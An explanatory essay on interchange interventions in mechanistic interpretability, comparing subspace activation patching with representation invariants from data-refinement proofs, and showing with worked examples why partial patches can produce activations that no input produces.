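# Representation invariants and the activation manifold in interchange interventions

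## How interchange interventions test what a network computes

An interchange intervention is an experiment on a trained neural network. A researcher runs the network on one input, overwrites some of its internal numbers with those it computed on another input, and lets the computation finish. If the output changes as a particular algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the overwritten numbers represent one of the algorithm's variables. Researchers use the method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow.

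An interchange intervention relies on a map from a network's detailed states (thousands of numbers) to abstract ones (a value such as "carry the one"). Programmers use the same kind of map to prove that, for example, a sorted array implements a mathematical set. They first write down the condition that valid arrays must satisfy, called the representation invariant, and define the map only on those arrays. Interpretability researchers mostly define the map without first stating such a condition. Does this omission matter?

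*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a general theory of maps from a network's values to those of a higher-level causal model. It leaves the map undefined for any value that no input produces. But it applies this restriction to each part of the network separately, so two parts can satisfy it with values from two different inputs.

### Activations, the residual stream and the MLP layer

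A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. The list a layer computes for a given input is called its activation, or activation vector, and each number in the list comes from one unit, or neuron. If a layer with two neurons computes 0.6 and 1.3 on some input, its activation is (0.6, 1.3), a point in a plane. The activation of a layer with 768 neurons is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

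Most of the networks discussed here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's embedding, which is its starting vector, and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers, each made up of several attention heads working in parallel, bring in information from other token positions. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on one position at a time. For example, if a two-dimensional stream starts with the embedding (1, 0) and the attention layer adds (0, 2), the MLP layer receives (1, 2) as its input.

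The MLP layer first multiplies the stream vector by a matrix that spreads it over a larger number of hidden neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each neuron. A second matrix, the down-projection, brings the result back to the size of the stream. Three hidden neurons are enough for the toy case. Let the first matrix have the rows (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), so that (1, 2) becomes (3, 1, −2). A common nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves (3, 1, 0), the hidden activation of the layer. Let the down-projection W have the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Then W turns (3, 1, 0) into (4, 0), and the stream moves from (1, 2) to (5, 2). (Real transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, a step that this example omits.)

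Because W maps three numbers to two, some changes to the hidden activation don't affect the output. These changes form the null space of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero, which here are the multiples of (1, −1, 0). For example, adding (1, −1, 0) to the hidden activation (3, 1, 0) gives (4, 0, 0), and W maps both activations to (4, 0). The row space, which consists of all linear combinations of W's rows, is perpendicular to the null space, and any nonzero change within it alters the output. Every hidden activation splits in exactly one way into a null-space part and a row-space part. For (3, 1, 0), these are (1, −1, 0) and (2, 2, 0), and only the row-space part affects the output.

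In real networks the null space is large. GPT-2 Small has a down-projection that maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The hidden activation affects the rest of the network only through the down-projection, so the activations for two inputs can differ by any amount along those dimensions without that difference by itself changing anything downstream.

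### Swapping a whole state

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the basic experiment with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The first serves as the source, the input that supplies the activation, and the second as the base, the input whose run the researcher changes. The place where the change happens, a particular component at a particular layer and token position, is the site. The procedure is short:

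1. Run the network on the source and store the activation at the site.
2. Run the network on the base, and when the computation arrives at the site, put the stored activation in place of the one just computed.
3. Let the later layers work from the altered value, and read off the output.

If the network now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the site probably helps recall where landmarks are. This swap is a whole-state patch because it copies everything at the site. Many papers call the procedure activation patching. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, note that this name also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise to them, while "interchange intervention" means only copying them from another input. They also repeat a common argument for copying, which is that it gives a component only values that it would take on some input.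 This is always true at the site of a whole-state patch. When the researcher copies only part of an activation, the copied part has a value that some input produces, but the whole activation may not.

Finding that a site matters does not reveal the algorithm the network uses. To test a proposed algorithm, the researcher writes it as a high-level model, a small program with named variables, and makes the same swap in the program. Mueller and colleagues give the example of two-digit addition. The hypothesis is that the network adds the units, stores a carry of 0 or 1, and uses the carry when it adds the tens. Suppose the base is 17 + 25, where the carry is 1, and the source is 30 + 47, where it is 0. Running the program on the base with the source's carry gives 32 instead of 42. This is the counterfactual label, the answer the network should give after the matching swap if the hypothesis is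 right and the researcher has chosen the right activations to copy. The patch can produce 32 only if it transfers the carry and leaves the rest of the base unchanged. Transferring everything about the source would give 77, and transferring nothing would leave the answer at 42.

### Swapping part of a state

So the researcher needs a way to copy one component of a vector. Write h_b for the activation at the site on the base and h_s for the one on the source. Choose a linear subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional analogue through the origin, and let the columns of a matrix P be perpendicular vectors of length one that span it (orthonormal columns, in the usual term). The subspace patch puts this vector at the site:

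h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

The intervention subtracts the base activation from the source activation, multiplies the difference by PPᵀ to keep only the component in the subspace, and adds that component to the base activation. The resulting vector agrees with the source inside the subspace and with the base in every perpendicular direction.

Let h_b be (1, 3) and h_s be (5, 1), and let the subspace be the diagonal line through (1, 1). The difference h_s − h_b is (4, −2), its component along the diagonal is (1, 1), and the patched vector is (2, 4). Its coordinates add up to 6, as in the source, and the first minus the second is −2, as in the base. If P spans the whole space, PPᵀ changes nothing and the formula gives h_s, the whole-state patch. If P picks out only the first axis, the result is (5, 3), which swaps the value of one neuron. Neither run produced (2, 4), and researchers disagree about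 whether the effects of such vectors can be illusions.

Interventions swap values along diagonals because swapping neurons assumes that each variable has neurons to itself. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) built a tiny network in which that assumption fails. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its only hidden layer just rotates the pair of inputs by 20 degrees. It then adds the two hidden numbers, subtracts 1.8 and answers "true" if the result is positive. On the inputs (0, 1), the hidden activation is (−0.34, 0.94) and the network correctly answers "false". On (1, 1), the activation is (0.60, 1.28) and it correctly answers "true".

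To test whether the first neuron carries the first input, we can use (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. With the first input switched to 1, AND should give "true". Copying the first neuron gives (0.60, 0.94), and 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 is −0.26, so the network outputs "false". The test fails even though the network computes AND correctly on every input, because the hidden layer represents the first input along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which is the first axis rotated by 20 degrees. Patching along that direction gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true". Every swap along the rotated axes gives the output that AND requires.

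There is also a reason to expect this in transformers. Elhage and colleagues observed that rotating the residual stream, together with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In theory, then, there is no reason for a variable to lie along the stream's coordinate axes rather than in other directions. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the axes do have some special standing in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the optimisation algorithm used in training. Inside an MLP layer, the axes are special by design because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders,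 which are auxiliary networks that re-describe each activation with a few active features. A search over rotated subspaces can choose the neuron axes as well as other directions, so researchers don't have to decide beforehand whether the axes are special.

### Learning the subspace and scoring it

We can read the right angle from the weights of the AND network, but in a language model nobody knows it beforehand. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks. The researcher chooses a site, a high-level variable and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. DAS starts from a random rotation and takes that many of its directions as the columns of P. For each of many pairs of base and source, it makes the subspace patch, lets the network finish, and measures the probability the network gives to the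 counterfactual label from the high-level model. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is small when the label is likely. Each step adjusts the rotation slightly to lower the loss.

Training changes only the rotation. The network's weights and the high-level model stay frozen, so the method can only look for a variable among the computations that the existing weights make possible. With several variables, the method gives each one its own perpendicular subspace and can patch them from several sources at once. The trained rotation, with a list of which dimensions go with which variable, is called an alignment map. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) allows any invertible matrix in place of a rotation and reserves the leftover dimensions for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. It calls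 the base the "target". In both versions the loss depends only on the output and has no term for whether the patched vector resembles anything the network computes on its own.

Researchers score an alignment map by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's. They normally compute it on pairs of base and source inputs that were not used in training. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA is ordinary task accuracy, as Geiger and colleagues note in *Causal Abstraction*.

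An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing which pairs it was measured on. Mueller and colleagues point out that, in the addition example, swapping the carry between randomly chosen sums changes the correct answer only half the time, so a patch with no effect would score about 50 percent. In half of their test pairs, the answer has to change, and they discard any pair where the unpatched network gets either input wrong.

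### Indirect object identification

Much of the argument over subspace patches concerns one small language task, indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that introduce two people, name one of them again as the giver of something, and stop just before the recipient. The correct continuation is the indirect object, the name that has occurred only once. The paper describes an algorithm that suffices for the task: find the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

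Makelov and colleagues use pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start. Both should end in "Mary". The only difference between them is which name comes first, and that is the high-level variable. It does its work in a slightly more specific version of the algorithm: note whether the repeated name stood first or second in the opening clause, then output the name from the other place. (Mueller and colleagues use a model of the task with two variables, one for the position of the repeated name and one for its identity.)

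In this example, the base is the "Mary and John" sentence and the source is the "John and Mary" sentence, where the repeated name, John, comes first. If the algorithm is given that position while it works on the base, it outputs the second name, which in the base is John. The counterfactual label is a wrong answer that neither sentence produces by itself and that copying the source's answer into the base could not produce.

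A patch at a single site may move the network towards "John" without changing its answer, because several components contribute to the choice. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure the logit difference, which is the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John", and report the percentage by which a patch reduces it. If the difference falls from 3 to 1.5, the reduction is 50 percent, even though the network still answers "Mary" and the patch counts as a failure in the IIA. If the reduction exceeds 100 percent, "John" has the higher score.

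## How data refinement limits an abstraction function to valid states

Programmers who keep abstract objects in a computer's memory have to say what the stored data stand for, much as researchers do with an alignment map. *Proof of correctness of data representations* (Hoare, 1972) gave programmers a standard way to prove such a map correct, though Hoare described the paper as little more than a belated formalisation of other people's work. Replacing an abstract object with stored data, while keeping all the behaviour its users can observe, is now called data refinement.

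The abstraction function maps stored states to abstract values. Hoare's method combines it with a representation invariant and proofs about each operation. Meyer (2016), in *Class invariants*, points out a small slip in Hoare's paper, where Hoare refers to a "representation function" in the opposite direction. No such function exists in general, because one abstract object may have many stored forms.

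### A set stored in an array

Consider a set of integers. Its user can insert a number, remove one, and ask whether the set contains one. A set has no order and no repetitions, whereas memory consists of cells in a fixed order, and two cells can hold the same number. Suppose the programmer stores the set as an array a with two cells and a count n. The first n cells hold the members, and whatever is in the other cells doesn't count. The code works as follows:

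- new() puts 0 in both cells and sets n to 0.
- insert(x) looks for x in the first n cells. If x isn't there, insert writes it into cell n + 1 and raises n by 1.
- remove(x) goes through the first n cells and stops at the first one that holds x. It copies the last member, a[n], into that cell and lowers n by 1. If no cell holds x, it does nothing.
- contains(x) returns "yes" if one of the first n cells holds x, and "no" otherwise.

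Copying the last member into the gap saves moving all the later members along by one. The cell that removal frees keeps its old number:

| Call | a | n | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| new() | [0, 0] | 0 | {} |
| insert(9) | [9, 0] | 1 | {9} |
| insert(4) | [9, 4] | 2 | {4, 9} |
| remove(9) | [4, 4] | 1 | {4} |

At the end both cells hold 4, but n is 1, so only the first cell counts and the state means {4}.

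The abstraction function, A, collects the first n cells into a set:

A(a, n) = {a[1], …, a[n]}

The representation invariant, I, rules out repetitions among those cells:

I(a, n): 0 ≤ n ≤ 2, and a[i] ≠ a[j] whenever 1 ≤ i < j ≤ n

The abstraction function A applies only to states that satisfy the invariant I. In the words of a University of Washington course handout, the invariant "defines the domain of the abstraction function". According to MIT's course reading *Abstraction Functions & Rep Invariants* (2022), every abstract value needs at least one stored form and may have several. Here ([9, 4], 2) and ([4, 9], 2) both stand for {4, 9}, and an operation may replace one with the other without its user noticing.

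A state with n = 3 is invalid because the formula for A refers to a third cell, which doesn't exist. The formula does work for the state ([4, 4], 2), where it gives {4, 4}, the same set as {4}. The programmer has to exclude this state because remove stops at the first match and would leave the second 4 behind. The Washington handout has a similar example, in which a string stores a set of characters. Its formula covers strings with duplicates, but its remove operation gives the wrong set on them. So to find the invariant, we have to look at what the operations do as well as at the abstraction function.

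A different remove operation would allow a different invariant. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Representation Invariants* (2005) compares two versions of the character set. In one, add does not insert duplicates and remove deletes the first match. In the other, add inserts duplicates and remove deletes every match. Both versions are correct, but the string "cbba" is invalid in the first and means {a, b, c} in the second.

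Choosing which strings are valid doesn't determine what they mean. The later MIT reading describes a third version in which each pair of characters gives the ends of a range, so "acgg" stands for {a, b, c, g}. The same string would stand for {a, c, g} if it were read character by character. The programmer has to decide both which states are valid and how to interpret them, and write both decisions down. Otherwise, two people working on different operations may each write sensible code for a different interpretation.

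### The proof obligations

Write s for a stored state (a, n), and remove(s, x) for the state that the code produces from s. For the array set, the programmer has to prove the following:

1. The constructor establishes the invariant: I(new()), and A(new()) = {}.
2. Each operation preserves it: if I(s), then I(remove(s, x)).
3. Each operation agrees with its abstract counterpart: if I(s), then A(remove(s, x)) = A(s) \ {x}, where the backslash means "without".

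The insert operation has its own versions of the second and third obligations, with A(s) ∪ {x}, the set with x added, on the right-hand side. The contains operation changes nothing, so it only has to return "yes" exactly when x belongs to A(s).

The third obligation requires two routes from a stored state to an abstract value to give the same result. The first route runs the code and then applies A. The second applies A and then performs the operation on the mathematical set. For example, the code for remove(9) turns ([9, 4], 2) into ([4, 4], 1), which A maps to {4}. On the second route, A maps ([9, 4], 2) to {4, 9}, and removing 9 leaves {4}. When the two routes agree, mathematicians say that their diagram commutes.

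A proof has to cover all valid states. For remove, suppose that I(s) holds. If x isn't in the first n cells, the code changes nothing, and removing x from A(s) changes nothing either. If x is in cell i, the invariant guarantees that no other cell among the first n holds it. Copying a[n] into cell i and lowering n therefore removes x and keeps every other member exactly once. If x was the last member, the copy has no effect and lowering n drops it. The new state satisfies I, and its abstract value is A(s) \ {x}. This argument fails without the guarantee that x occurs only once.

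Some operations work only under a condition. For example, insert needs a free cell if x is new. The user doesn't know about cells, and can only make sure that the set has fewer than two members. *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (Shaw, 2025) therefore restates Hoare's requirements as three theorems for each operation. First, the code must meet its own specification. Second, the condition the user can check must imply the condition the code needs. Third, what the code guarantees afterwards must imply what the user expects.

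For insert, Shaw's second theorem again depends on the invariant. Without repetitions, n equals the number of members, so a set with fewer than two members leaves a cell free. For ([4, 4], 2), the formula for A gives a set with one member, but the array is full.

Once the programmer has proved these conditions, induction on the number of calls shows that any sequence of calls to the array code gives the same answers as the same sequence performed on a mathematical set. MIT lecture slides on computer systems state this as the theorem that every trace (sequence of visible events) of the program is also a trace of the specification. Courses also teach the method for much larger objects. The examples in *Formal Verification of Systems Software* (Howell and Kapritsos, 2025) include file systems and lock services, and the proof again starts from an abstraction function and an invariant that holds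 in the initial state.

### Why invalid states carry no obligations

The second and third obligations both begin with "if I(s)", so they don't apply to states that violate I. This is safe because a new object satisfies the invariant and every operation preserves it, so no operation ever starts from an invalid state. Meyer, Arkadova and Kogtenkov (2021) compare this with mathematical induction in *The concept of class invariant in object-oriented programming*. Someone who has proved that a property holds for 0, and that it holds for each number's successor whenever it holds for that number, can assert it for 386 without going back through 385 and 384.

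If the induction failed, callers would have to prove that an object was valid before each operation, a requirement that Meyer and colleagues call the "Scandalous Obligation". Otherwise, the programmer would have to make every operation handle every possible state. The OpenCourseWare lecture mentions doubly linked lists, in which each item points to the next and the previous one. These pointers can form arrangements that don't correspond to any sequence, and programmers would rather not write special cases for them. Excluding invalid states also allows faster code, such as a remove operation that can stop at the first match.

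Programmers sometimes want an operation to make an object invalid. Leino and Nelson, in *Data abstraction and information hiding*, give the example of closing a file, which frees the resources behind the object and leaves it unusable. They treat validity as an explicit condition that most operations require and some destroy. Their automatic checker has to prove that the object is valid wherever the program calls an operation that requires it. An operation with this requirement still doesn't have to work on invalid objects.

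All of this concerns states that the operations produce. Suppose instead that someone takes the object in the state a = [4, 4], n = 1 and replaces its count with the count from another valid object, a = [3, 5], n = 2. The result is a = [4, 4], n = 2. If the user calls remove(4), the code finds 4 in the first cell, copies the 4 from the second cell over it, and lowers n to 1, which returns the object to a = [4, 4], n = 1. contains(4) then returns "yes", even though the user has just removed 4.

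This doesn't reveal a bug in remove, which works on every valid state. Nor is there anything wrong with either of the copied-together parts. The array [4, 4] occurs in a valid state with n = 1, and the count 2 occurs in a valid state with [3, 5]. It is the combination that violates the invariant. In a passage that Meyer quotes, Hoare describes the invariant as placing "a constraint on the possible combinations of values which they may take", where "they" are the stored variables. Checking each variable separately can't enforce a constraint of this kind. Copying the array and the count together would have been safe, since it would have given ([3, 5], 2), a state that the other object was already in. (A whole-state patch is safe at its own site for the same reason.)

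The effect of copying the count also depends on data that the abstraction function ignores. If the user inserts 4, inserts 9 and then removes 9, the object ends in the state ([4, 9], 1), which represents {4}, just as ([4, 4], 1) does. Copying n = 2 into this object gives ([4, 9], 2), a valid state that represents {4, 9}, so the removed 9 is back in the set. The same copy therefore has different effects on two objects with the same abstract value, because their unused cells hold different numbers.

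In every valid state, n equals the size of the set. A set's size is determined by its members, so the copy cannot give {4} the size of {3, 5}. These two sets alone do not determine which set should result, so there is no abstract operation for the copy to agree with.

### Reachable states and larger invariants

MIT's handout *Abstraction Functions and Invariants* (2006) treats a module as a state machine that changes state whenever a program calls one of the module's procedures. The reachable states are the initial states and any others that a sequence of calls can lead to. The slides from the same course require the two routes to agree only from reachable states, and define an invariant as a property that all reachable states have.

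We could in principle define the valid states as the reachable ones, which form the smallest set that contains the starting state and that no operation leads out of. But to show that a state is reachable, we have to find a sequence of calls that produces it, and to show that it isn't, we have to rule out every sequence. The Washington handout advises programmers to write only invariants that they can check by examining the stored state, without knowing what it means or which operations created it. "The first n cells are all different" is such a condition.

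An invariant may therefore include states that no sequence of calls produces, as long as the operations preserve it and the proof obligations hold for every state it includes. The array set has no such states with the code above, because suitable insertions and removals can leave any numbers in the unused cells. But if remove also wrote 0 into the cell it frees, the example would end in ([4, 0], 1), and no sequence of calls could reach ([4, 4], 1). The old invariant would still admit that state, which is harmless because no operation reads beyond the first n cells. The second 4 can't affect any answer, and the next insert would overwrite it.

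The programmer can enlarge the set only so far. Suppose the programmer kept only the condition 0 ≤ n ≤ 2 from the invariant. Every reachable state satisfies this condition, and every operation preserves it. But the condition also admits ([4, 4], 2), where removing 4 leaves {4} instead of the empty set, so the third obligation fails.

An operation can also fail to preserve a condition that is true of all reachable states. Suppose the array has three cells and the condition is that the first two differ whenever n is at least 2. All reachable states satisfy it, since their members don't repeat, but so does the unreachable state ([4, 5, 5], 3). From there, remove(4) copies the last 5 into the first cell and gives ([5, 5, 5], 2), which violates the condition, so the programmer can't complete the induction. Requiring the first n cells all to differ fixes this, because it excludes ([4, 5, 5], 3).

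An invariant can also be too strong. If the programmer also requires all unused cells to contain 0, the original remove violates this requirement the first time it fills a gap, when ([9, 4], 2) becomes ([4, 4], 1). The programmer must then either drop the requirement or change the code to clear the cell. A good invariant thus lies between the reachable states and the largest set on which the code behaves correctly, and the programmer has some freedom in choosing it.

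### Representation exposure

The induction also assumes that only the object's own operations change its stored state, though none of the formulas includes this assumption. If outside code can change that state, the proofs about the operations no longer guarantee anything about the object. Programmers call this representation exposure. The simplest case is outside code overwriting n. Programmers can prevent this by declaring a and n private, so that the language rejects any outside code that refers to them.

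Private variables don't prevent every leak. Suppose the array set has an extra operation, members(), that returns the array itself rather than a copy. A user calls it in the state ([9, 4], 2) and writes 4 into the first cell of what looks like a list of results. The object is now in the state ([4, 4], 2), although the user never mentioned a or n. The OpenCourseWare lecture gives a more realistic case, an interval of time that stores a start date, an end date and the duration between them. If the interval keeps the same date objects that its user passed in, the user can later change one of them and make the stored duration wrong.

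The usual remedy is defensive copying, in which the object copies whatever it receives and returns copies rather than the originals. This takes time and memory. The later MIT reading recommends data types whose values can never change, because a program can share those freely. It also calls for students to write a short argument next to the invariant explaining, for each part of the stored state, why outside code cannot reach it.

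Such arguments get harder as programs grow. Meyer describes a bank account that stores a list of deposits, a list of withdrawals and a balance, which must equal total deposits minus total withdrawals. If another object holds a reference to the list of deposits, it can add a deposit of 80 without updating the balance. The list is still valid, and every operation has preserved the invariant of its own class, but the account is inconsistent. O'Hearn, Yang and Reynolds (2009) explain that it is difficult to track every copy of a memory address, and so to know that none of them points into a module's internals.

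According to Tennent's *Correctness of Data Representations in Algol-like Languages*, Hoare regarded the validity of his method as "a fairly obvious theorem". But a rigorous proof for realistic languages required a new mathematical model. Nobody had a satisfactory account of how local variables, which only one part of a program can access, behave when procedures can take other procedures as arguments.

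An operation may break the invariant while it is running, as long as it restores it before finishing. When remove(9) runs on ([9, 4], 2), it first copies 4 into the first cell and then lowers n. Between these two steps the state is ([4, 4], 2), the same invalid state that the copied count produced. Other code normally can't see this state, but some operations call outside code before they finish, and that code may call back into the object. If it called remove(4) between the two steps and then checked whether the set contained 4, the answer would be "yes".

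In 2016, an attacker took $50 million from the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Meyer and colleagues trace the theft to a callback of this kind. To prevent such failures, they propose requiring an object to satisfy its own invariant before it calls an operation on another object. Under this rule, remove would have to lower n before calling anything outside the object.

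### Checking the invariant at run time

Because proofs are laborious, many programmers instead test the invariant while the program runs. They write a procedure, conventionally named checkRep, that examines the stored state and stops the program if it finds a violation. For the array set, it would check that n lies between 0 and 2 and that the first n cells are all different. Given ([4, 4], 2), it would stop the program before anyone received a wrong answer.

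The later MIT reading calls for a check at the end of every operation that creates or changes an object, and recommends checks in the other operations as well. The OpenCourseWare lecture puts checks at both the beginning and the end of every public operation. In the running example, removing 4 takes the object from the invalid ([4, 4], 2) to the valid ([4, 4], 1), where the only symptom of the error is that 4 is still there. A check at the beginning of remove would catch the error, but a check only at the end would miss it.

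These checks can take longer than the operations they protect. Searching an array of 1,000 members for a number takes at most 1,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair of members takes 499,500. The Washington handout suggests turning off the time-consuming parts in released software, but only after measurements confirm that they slow it down. It recommends keeping them during testing, where they also expose mistakes in the invariant. For example, if a programmer had wrongly required unused cells to contain 0, the check would fail the first time a removal filled a gap.

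A failed check proves that something has gone wrong, because the object can't represent any abstract value. According to the OpenCourseWare lecture, an object that passes represents some abstract value, but not necessarily the right one. For example, copying the count 2 into ([4, 9], 1) produces ([4, 9], 2), which passes every test that checkRep can make, even though the set now contains a number that its user had removed.

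## Why swapping part of an activation can produce one that no input produces

In the array set, combining a valid count with a valid array gave a state that no operation produces. A subspace patch can similarly give an activation that no input produces, because it combines one component of the source's activation with the remaining components of the base's. Whether some input produces the result depends on the subspace and on the shape of the set of natural activations, which are those the unmodified network computes on the inputs under study.

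### Swapping coordinates

Grant and colleagues start with a disc. Suppose a layer has two neurons and its natural activations fill the disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), copying the first neuron's value from the source into the base gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. In general, the swap combines the source's first value, u₁, with the base's second value, v₂, and the result is outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > 1.

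If we draw both points uniformly at random from the disc, the swapped point lies outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or only about 9 percent. But if the natural activations form only the circle at the disc's edge, almost every swap produces a point off the circle, because the result stays on it only when u₂ and v₂ have the same absolute value.

Let M be a non-empty set of vectors with d coordinates. M is closed under swaps if copying any selection of coordinates from one member into another always gives a member of M. Let I₁ be the set of values that the first coordinate takes in M, I₂ the set of values that the second takes, and so on. Grant and colleagues prove that M is closed under swaps exactly when it equals the product I₁ × … × I_d, which contains every combination of those values.

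If M contains every combination of the values that occur in each coordinate, a swap can't leave M, since it only recombines those values. Conversely, suppose M is closed under swaps, and let (t₁, …, t_d) be any combination of values that occur in their respective coordinates. Some member of M has t₁ as its first coordinate. We can copy t₂ into it from a member that has t₂ in second place, then copy t₃ in the same way, and so on up to t_d. Each step gives a member of M because M is closed, so (t₁, …, t_d) is in M. For example, if M contains (1, 5, 5), (8, 2, 8) and (9, 9, 3), two swaps lead from (1, 5, 5) to (1, 2, 5) and then to (1, 2, 3).

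If M is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then each I is an interval and M is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Discs, ellipsoids and tilted boxes are convex but don't have this shape, so swaps can produce points outside them. A set that isn't convex can be closed under swaps without being a box, as with the four corners of an upright square.

### Swapping along a subspace

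A subspace patch splits each activation into two parts instead of separating every coordinate. The parts are p, the component in the chosen subspace, and q, the component perpendicular to it. Let A be the set of all p that occur in natural activations and B the set of all q that do. The patch takes p from the source and q from the base.

The same argument now needs only one step. If the natural set contains p + q for every p in A and every q in B, no patch can leave it. Conversely, suppose that no patch leaves it, and pick any p in A and any q in B. Some input has the component p and some input has the component q. With the first as source and the second as base, the patch gives p + q, which must therefore be natural. So patches along the subspace are safe exactly when the natural set is the product of its two projections. (If DAS gives several variables their own subspaces and patches them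 from different sources, the set has to be the product of all these blocks.)

This is a weaker condition than closure under all coordinate swaps. A solid cylinder isn't a box, but a patch that copies the whole plane of its round cross-section stays inside, because every point of the cross-section occurs at every height. A patch that copies only one direction within that plane can land outside the cylinder, as it can with the disc.

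Rotating the axes can give a set of activations the product form. In the AND network of Geiger and colleagues, the four possible inputs produce the activations (0, 0), (0.94, 0.34), (−0.34, 0.94) and (0.60, 1.28), which are the corners of a tilted square. Copying the first neuron's value from the fourth activation into the third gives (0.60, 0.94), which no input produces. Swapping coordinates along axes rotated by 20 degrees always gives one of the four corners.

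A rotation can also destroy the product form. The square with corners (±1, ±1) is closed under swaps of single neurons. But copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the corner (1, 1) into the corner (1, −1) gives (2, 0), which is outside the square. No rotation gives a disc the product form, because a rotated disc is still a disc.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) suggests that few directions are safe to swap. It proves, under assumptions about how the data arise, that requiring every pair of variables to have the product form determines the variables up to order, shift and scale. Mixing two of them by a rotation would then break the form. Nothing in the DAS loss favours the few rotations that preserve it.

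### Correlated variables and impossible combinations

The product condition depends on which combinations occur, not how often. Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*, give the example of animal photographs, where cows mostly stand on grass and camels on sand. Animal and background are strongly correlated, but a cow can still appear on sand, so the photographs can still cover the full product of animals and backgrounds. They call this property factorized support, where the support is the set of values with positive probability. Statistical independence implies factorized support, but factorized support does not imply independence.

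*Desiderata for Representation Learning* (Wang and Jordan, 2021) derives the same condition from a causal model in which a common cause makes the variables correlated. The product form follows if the common cause never rules out a value that a variable can otherwise take.

Correlation alone therefore doesn't make a swap leave the support, but an impossible combination does. In another example of Grant and colleagues, an activation has four coordinates, and the first two are always equal. The output is the first coordinate minus the second, plus half the sum of the other two. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Copying only the second coordinate produces (1, 3, 1, 1), whose output is −1, just like the source's, although the first two coordinates cancel on every natural input. (They consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models.)

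We could avoid this departure by rotating to the sum and difference of the first two coordinates. The difference is always 0, so swapping the sum keeps the two coordinates equal. But this works only because the swap copies both coordinates together, so we no longer treat them as separate variables.

Patching an algorithm's intermediate variable can also create an impossible combination, because the variable depends on the inputs. In 17 + 25, the units digits 7 and 5 force a carry of 1. Changing the carry to 0 while keeping these digits would give 32 instead of 42. If the patched site encodes both the digits and the carry, no input produces this combination there, so a patch that changes only the carry must produce an activation outside the natural set. If the network has already discarded the digits at that site, the patched activation can stay within the natural set.

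In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) gave sums and products of numbers below 100 to three models with six to eight billion parameters (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 and Pythia) and read the residual stream at the equals sign. They could decode the target concept, such as an operand, a carry or a digit of the answer, in 89 percent of 1,620 combinations of model, layer and concept. Between 78 and 91 percent of concept pairs also shared directions more closely than expected by chance. Digits and carry therefore seem to often coexist at the position where the model outputs the answer.

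Roth and colleagues also measure the worst departure, as the largest distance from any possible recombination to its nearest natural point. This is the Hausdorff distance between the set and its product. For coordinate swaps on the disc, it is √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, at (1, 1). They estimate this distance from samples and use it to train networks whose variables can combine freely. Because no realistic dataset contains all combinations of many variables, they compare the variables two at a time. Sampling activations has the same limit, since a combination missing from the sample may be impossible or just rare.

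### The length of the edit

Looking for unusually large edits can fail to catch these departures. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses a geometric fact that shows why. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between source and base, and let v = PPᵀΔ be the part that the patch copies. Since v lies in the subspace and the remainder Δ − v is perpendicular to it, the base, the patched vector and the source form a right triangle with its right angle at the patched vector. By Thales' theorem, the patched vector lies on the sphere whose diameter joins the base and the source.

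In the earlier numerical example, the base was (1, 3), the source (5, 1) and the patched vector (2, 4). The sphere's centre is (3, 2), the midpoint of the base and source, and all three vectors are √5 ≈ 2.24 from it. The edit to the base has length 1.41, while the whole difference between base and source has length 4.47.

By Pythagoras' theorem, the edit is then never longer than a whole-state patch. On the disc, the swap moves the base by 1 and the whole-state patch moves it by 1.41, but only the swap ends outside the disc. The length of the patched vector is not much more informative, because it is at most √2 times the length of the longer original. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a learned patch can therefore activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural activations, while the patched state stays at the scale of natural states.

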